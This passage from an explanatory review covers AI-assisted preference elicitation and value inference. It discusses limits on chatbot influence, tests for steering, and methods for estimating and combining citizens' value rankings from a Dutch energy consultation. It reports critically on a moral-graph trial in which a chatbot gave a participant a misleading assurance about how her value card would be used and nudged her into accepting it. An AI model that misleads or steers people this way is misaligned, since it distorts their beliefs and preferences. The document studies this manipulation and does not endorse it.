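- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want.
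- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence is the constraint most directly aimed at steering. It compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, summed over all time steps, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

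B limits the total influence. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, although as written it limits the size of the gap at any one time.

For example, suppose someone discusses two job offers with an assistant for four weeks, and her weekly ratings of how much free time matters are 5, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. If she had thought about it alone, they would have been 5, 5, 6 and 6. The gaps are 0, 2, 2 and 3, which total 7, so a limit of 5 would rule out the assistant's behaviour. But if the baseline is discussing the offers with a thoughtful friend, and her ratings would then have been 5, 6, 7 and 8, the total is only 3, which is within the limit.

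The same conversation can count as help or as steering, depending on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context, and that for education it might be a human tutor. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open, and they have not tested the framework in an experiment. A developer would also have to estimate the preferences the person would have formed in the baseline conversation, which never took place.

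Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because it relies on the preferences the person has at the end of the dialogue, which the system may have shaped. Someone won over by a chatbot will approve of the conversation that changed their mind. This constraint therefore needs support from the other constraints or from outside evidence.

### Telling reflection from steering

A change of mind doesn't by itself show that a chatbot has steered someone. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, reinforced their views or always disagreed with them. Opinions changed for 31% of people with the balanced chatbot, 33% with the reinforcing one and 59% with the one that disagreed, so many people evidently reconsider even without opposition. The difference between 31% and 59% is better evidence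 of influence, because the two groups differed in which chatbot they happened to get.

The same comparison would work for dialogues about preferences. Researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers that suggest different considerations, then check whether the groups' preferences differ. A difference might only mean that one group had heard a good point that the other had missed. To test this, each group could then talk to the other interviewer. If people were weighing the considerations, the groups' preferences should converge once both had heard everything. If people's preferences always followed the last interviewer they talked to, that would suggest steering. Neither Blair and colleagues nor Klingefjord and colleagues ran such a test.

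Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI and rated it as impartial. Such ratings are not enough to show that an interviewer was fair, because people can miss a leading question.

Stability over time is another possible sign, but neither of the two dialogue studies questioned people again later. The closest evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (2026), which followed up with people about 22 months after they had written instructions for how an AI model should behave. Of 530 people, 92% agreed that their old instructions still represented their preferences. That is encouraging, but they had written the instructions without a reflective dialogue, and they saw them again before responding. Asking them to write new instructions first would have been a harder test. Stability also can't rule out steering, since a planted view may last for years.

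Researchers could also explain how the dialogue worked and ask whether people still stand by the result. In the moral graph trial, they could have told participants that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look wise and then let them vote again, but Klingefjord and colleagues report no such check. Blair and colleagues came a little closer, because some of their participants recognised in interviews that the suggestions had changed their definitions. But the study doesn't report whether they would have kept the new definitions after learning how the system chose its suggestions.

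Both designs gave people some freedom to disagree. Blair's participants could reject a suggested feature, and Klingefjord's could object to a card or answer "no" or "not sure" to a story. Neither paper reports how often people rejected a suggestion or how often an objection changed the result.

One published conversation from the moral graph trial shows why that matters. A participant who had called abortion murder received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the project's stated goal was a single model that would work for everyone. When she objected again, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she accepted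 the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript shows no change to the card.

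## Estimating citizens' values and asking when the evidence conflicts

Organizers of a public consultation rarely have time to talk at length with every participant. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people joined an online consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each divided 100 points among six policy options and could write a reason for every option they supported.

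Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used these answers to estimate each person's value preferences, such as whether they cared more about cost or about the landscape. They argue that governments need to know these preferences as well as which options are popular. For example, knowing whether people support solar panels for the environment or to save money would help with later decisions.

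### The three tasks of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides learning a society's values into three tasks, each of which needs both people and machines.

| Task | What people contribute | What machines contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: finding the values that matter for a decision | Explaining their views, naming the values, revising the list | Searching large amounts of text for possible values |
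| Estimation: working out how each person ranks those values | Choosing, giving reasons, reflecting, correcting mistakes | Detecting values in text, calculating rankings, picking questions |
| Aggregation: combining the individual rankings | Deciding what makes a compromise fair, objecting to the result | Calculating the compromise and explaining it |

In their example, Amber takes part in a consultation on Covid-19 rules. Her estimated ranking of values differs noticeably from society's, so her software agent looks for the cause. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute the comparison with everyone else. The agent could ask her why she voted for a particular proposal. This would give her a chance to correct any mistakes, though she may still disagree with the majority.

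The energy study is mainly about estimation, and Amber's kind of conversation did not take place in it.

### Linking values to options

The researchers had 3,229 written reasons from 876 people. Four annotators had marked the words in them that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18, from which the study used five. This table shows how many times the annotators found each value in the reasons for each option:

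| Policy option | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29 | 90 | 50 | 349 | 80 | 35 |
| Residents do it themselves | 22 | 85 | 29 | 40 | 131 | 305 |
| The market decides | 9 | 102 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15 | 85 | 269 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
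| Energy storage | 13 | 89 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 5 | 58 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

The program linked a value to an option if the value appeared at least 20 times for that option. Everyone started with the same links, which some methods then adjusted for each person.

### One citizen's ranking

Suppose a resident named Femke gives 50 points to the municipality, 30 to residents doing it themselves and 20 to large-scale generation. She supports the municipality because "someone has to take charge", which expresses the value of leadership. She supports the residents' option because she wants to decide what goes on her own roof, which expresses self-determination. She gives no reason for large-scale generation.

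**Choices alone.** A value's score is the total number of points she gave to the options linked to it. Leadership is linked to the municipality and residents' options, so it scores 50 + 30 = 80. Cost is linked to all six options, so it scores the full 100 and comes first or joint first for every citizen, whatever they choose.

Using her reasons alone, the program counts how often she mentions each value. She mentions leadership and self-determination once each, so they tie for first, and the other three values tie for last.

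Her choices therefore put cost and nature on top, while her reasons put them at the bottom. Liscio and colleagues tried three ways of using both:

- **Breaking ties.** If two values tie on her choices, the one she mentioned goes ahead. Leadership and self-determination move above cooperation, but cost and nature stay on top.
- **Putting reasons over choices.** If a value she mentioned for an option ranks below one she never mentioned, the program assumes that the unmentioned value had nothing to do with her support for that option, and removes the link.
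- **Comparing her reasons.** She mentioned leadership for one option and self-determination for another, although both values have links to both options. The program assumes that each value mattered only where she mentioned it.

The researchers got their best results by comparing reasons, then putting reasons over choices, then breaking ties. This is how Femke's scores change:

| Value | Choices alone | After comparing her reasons | After putting reasons over choices |
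|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Leadership | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Self-determination | 80 | 30 | 30 |

In her final ranking, leadership comes first, self-determination second, cost and nature tie for third, and cooperation comes last. The last step can't rank cost against nature because she mentioned neither.

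Trusting people's reasons over their choices is a normative assumption, and some such assumption is necessary because many preferences could explain the same choices. The researchers take theirs from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide what to do. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues give the example of Alice in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, the earlier paper that this study extends. Alice values privacy but shares a photo of her conference talk for the recognition. This one choice doesn't show that she is indifferent to privacy, but she probably would be indifferent if she never considered privacy when deciding what to share.

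People often leave out what seems obvious. Femke may not have mentioned cost because she took it for granted that the municipality shouldn't waste money. The program would infer from her silence that cost didn't matter to her.

### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons, then judged which of two values each participant ranked higher, or whether the values tied. In 27% of 1,047 judgements they said there was too little information to tell. When both gave an answer about the same pair, they agreed in only 122 of 269 cases (45%).

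*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the share of judgements that each method matched:

| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Where both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 23% | 29.4% | 27% |
| Reasons alone | 60% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| Breaking ties | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| Putting reasons over choices | 55% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
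| Comparing reasons | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| All three combined | 63% | 50.9% | 71.3% |

The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone did, but nearly all of that gain came from using the reasons. Of the 122 cases where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them in 87, and reasons alone matched them in 84.

Using choices alone was less accurate than guessing among the three possible answers, which would be right about a third of the time. This is partly because the researchers tested only pairs on which the methods disagreed, so the percentages don't show how accurate any method is overall. Comparing reasons was even less accurate, probably because it can lower the scores only of values a person has mentioned. For example, it cut Femke's score for leadership from 80 to 50 but left cost at 100.

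The test also favours reasons, because the evaluators read the same text that the annotators had labelled. In the lottery experiment, choices predicted better than written instructions, but there the task was to predict further choices. Neither evaluator could know what a participant had left unsaid, and nobody asked the participants whether their rankings were right. Liscio and colleagues say that consulting them would be the most effective check.

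### Choosing whom to question

When a citizen's choices conflict with her reasons, the software may have misread a reason, and she can correct the mistake. If it read her correctly, a question could lead her to reconsider, add a reason or move some points.

Few consultations could question everyone, so the proposed disambiguation strategy starts with the people whose two rankings differ most. For each pair of values, the program adds 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders and 1 if they tie in only one ranking. Cost and nature rank above leadership and self-determination in the ranking based on Femke's choices, but below them in the one based on her reasons. That reverses four pairs, which adds 8. Cooperation ties with each of the other four values in only one ranking, which adds 4. Her total is 12 out of a possible 20, compared with an average of 8 in the real data, so the system would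 probably question her early.

The system would ask a citizen whether it had identified the right values in her reasons, and her answers would also train the language model that labels the values in everyone else's reasons. Siebert and colleagues had imagined a more direct question, such as whether privacy is more important to her than social recognition.

The test used annotators' labels in place of answers from citizens. The researchers first trained a small Dutch language model on the labels for 10% of the available participants and hid the rest. In each of five rounds, they revealed the labels for the 39 people with the largest conflicts and retrained the model. They compared this method with choosing people at random and with choosing the reasons whose labels the model predicted with the least certainty.

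The targeted questions made no significant difference to how well the model labelled reasons or to the rankings. After using about 30% of the reasons, all three strategies came close to the results of training on all the data.

One explanation is that a large conflict doesn't mean a person's answer will be informative. Suppose someone's choices put all five values in a clear order, but they mention none of those values in their reasons. The two rankings then differ by 10, which is above average, even though the choices and reasons don't contradict each other. The strategy tended to pick people who had written less, and the model had little to learn from them. Choosing people by expected information gain would avoid this. The test also couldn't show whether questions help people reflect, because the answers came from stored labels that were fixed in advance.

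Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, suggest another way to decide what to ask about. They trained models to predict which arguments readers would interpret differently from one another, so that a moderator could ask further questions about them. The best model scored 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.51. They used arguments from other sources, labelled by four annotators, and did not test whether the extra questions would help.

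### Who decides the values and the links

The list of values came from the citizens' own words, but the citizens did not choose what went on it. In an appendix, Liscio and colleagues show that annotators applied the 18 values 4,433 times, and the five values in the study account for 47% of those labels. The researchers kept only values with at least 250 labels, which excluded liveability (188), fair distribution of benefits and burdens (185) and trust (112). They also dropped "necessity", which had 431, because they did not consider it a well-formed value. They say they used the shorter list to simplify the demonstration of their methods. In a real consultation, though, someone who cared most about fairness would get a ranking that didn't include it.

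The links between values and options depend on similar decisions, including the minimum of 20 labels for a link. Self-determination appeared exactly 20 times in the reasons for energy storage, so one label fewer would have removed the link. Cooperation appeared 17 times in the reasons for large-scale generation and got no link. A fixed threshold also makes links more likely for popular options, since more people write about them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference, as its proposers define it, doesn't include learning how well a decision serves a value.

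The labels depend on who reads the reasons. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labelled 50 reasons from the same consultation, using a list of 54 general values that the researchers then grouped into 20. Their agreement on the values was 0.014, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 on the topic of each reason. This suggests that a single set of labels can hide a lot of disagreement, though it doesn't measure the reliability of the original labels, which came from different annotators and a list made for the consultation.

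Dobrinoiu and colleagues also tested whether a small language model could predict each student's labels. With no information about the student, it scored 0.22 out of 1 on average. It did better when it saw how the student had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of several reasons, but its highest score for any student was only 0.44. The students were interpreting reasons written by other people, who could have explained what they meant.

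### What a ranking leaves out

Femke wants the municipality to organise the energy supply and residents to control their own roofs. These wishes are compatible, but her ranking puts leadership above self-determination, mainly because she gave the municipality 20 more points. An official who saw only the ranking might conclude that she would accept a municipal decision about her roof.

A ranking also can't represent that a person finds two values impossible to compare. Liscio and colleagues accept that some people may find them so, but they require a complete order because incomplete ones are harder to combine fairly.

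Objections are missing too, because participants could explain only the options they gave points to, and the annotators labelled only values that supported an option. Someone who gave large-scale generation no points because wind turbines would spoil the view could not record that reason.

It is also unclear how long a ranking stays valid. The study's case for estimating values rests partly on their being fairly stable over time. But Liscio (2024) put forward for debate, with his doctoral thesis *Context-specific value inference via hybrid intelligence*, the proposition that people construct value preferences when they make a decision. If so, Femke's ranking describes how she thought about these six options in 2020, and the municipality would need to ask her again before using it for a different decision.

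### Combining the rankings

Combining people's values into one compromise requires a decision about fairness. Suppose four residents give cost 10% of the total weight and a fifth gives it 60%. Minimising the total distance from everyone sets the weight at 10%. Minimising the largest distance from anyone sets it at 35%, which protects the fifth resident but matches nobody's preference. This second method is also easier to manipulate, because the fifth resident could raise the compromise to 50% by claiming to want 90%.

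In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) group people with similar values instead of seeking a single compromise. They used the value estimates for the 876 participants in the energy consultation. Their program repeatedly moves each person's values towards those of similar people, while also pulling them back towards where they started. It connects two people only if the difference between their values is within a set limit. The strictest limit they tried produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and the loosest produced a single group. They preferred a setting with eight groups, whose members were much closer to their group's values than to a single compromise. Becoming a major energy supplier was the best option for one group and the worst for another.

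In principle, each person says how far they are willing to compromise, but in this test the researchers set the same limit for everyone, based on the differences between participants. Any errors in the original estimates also carry over into the groups. If the program misread Femke's silence about cost, it could place her with people who really don't mind what the policy costs.
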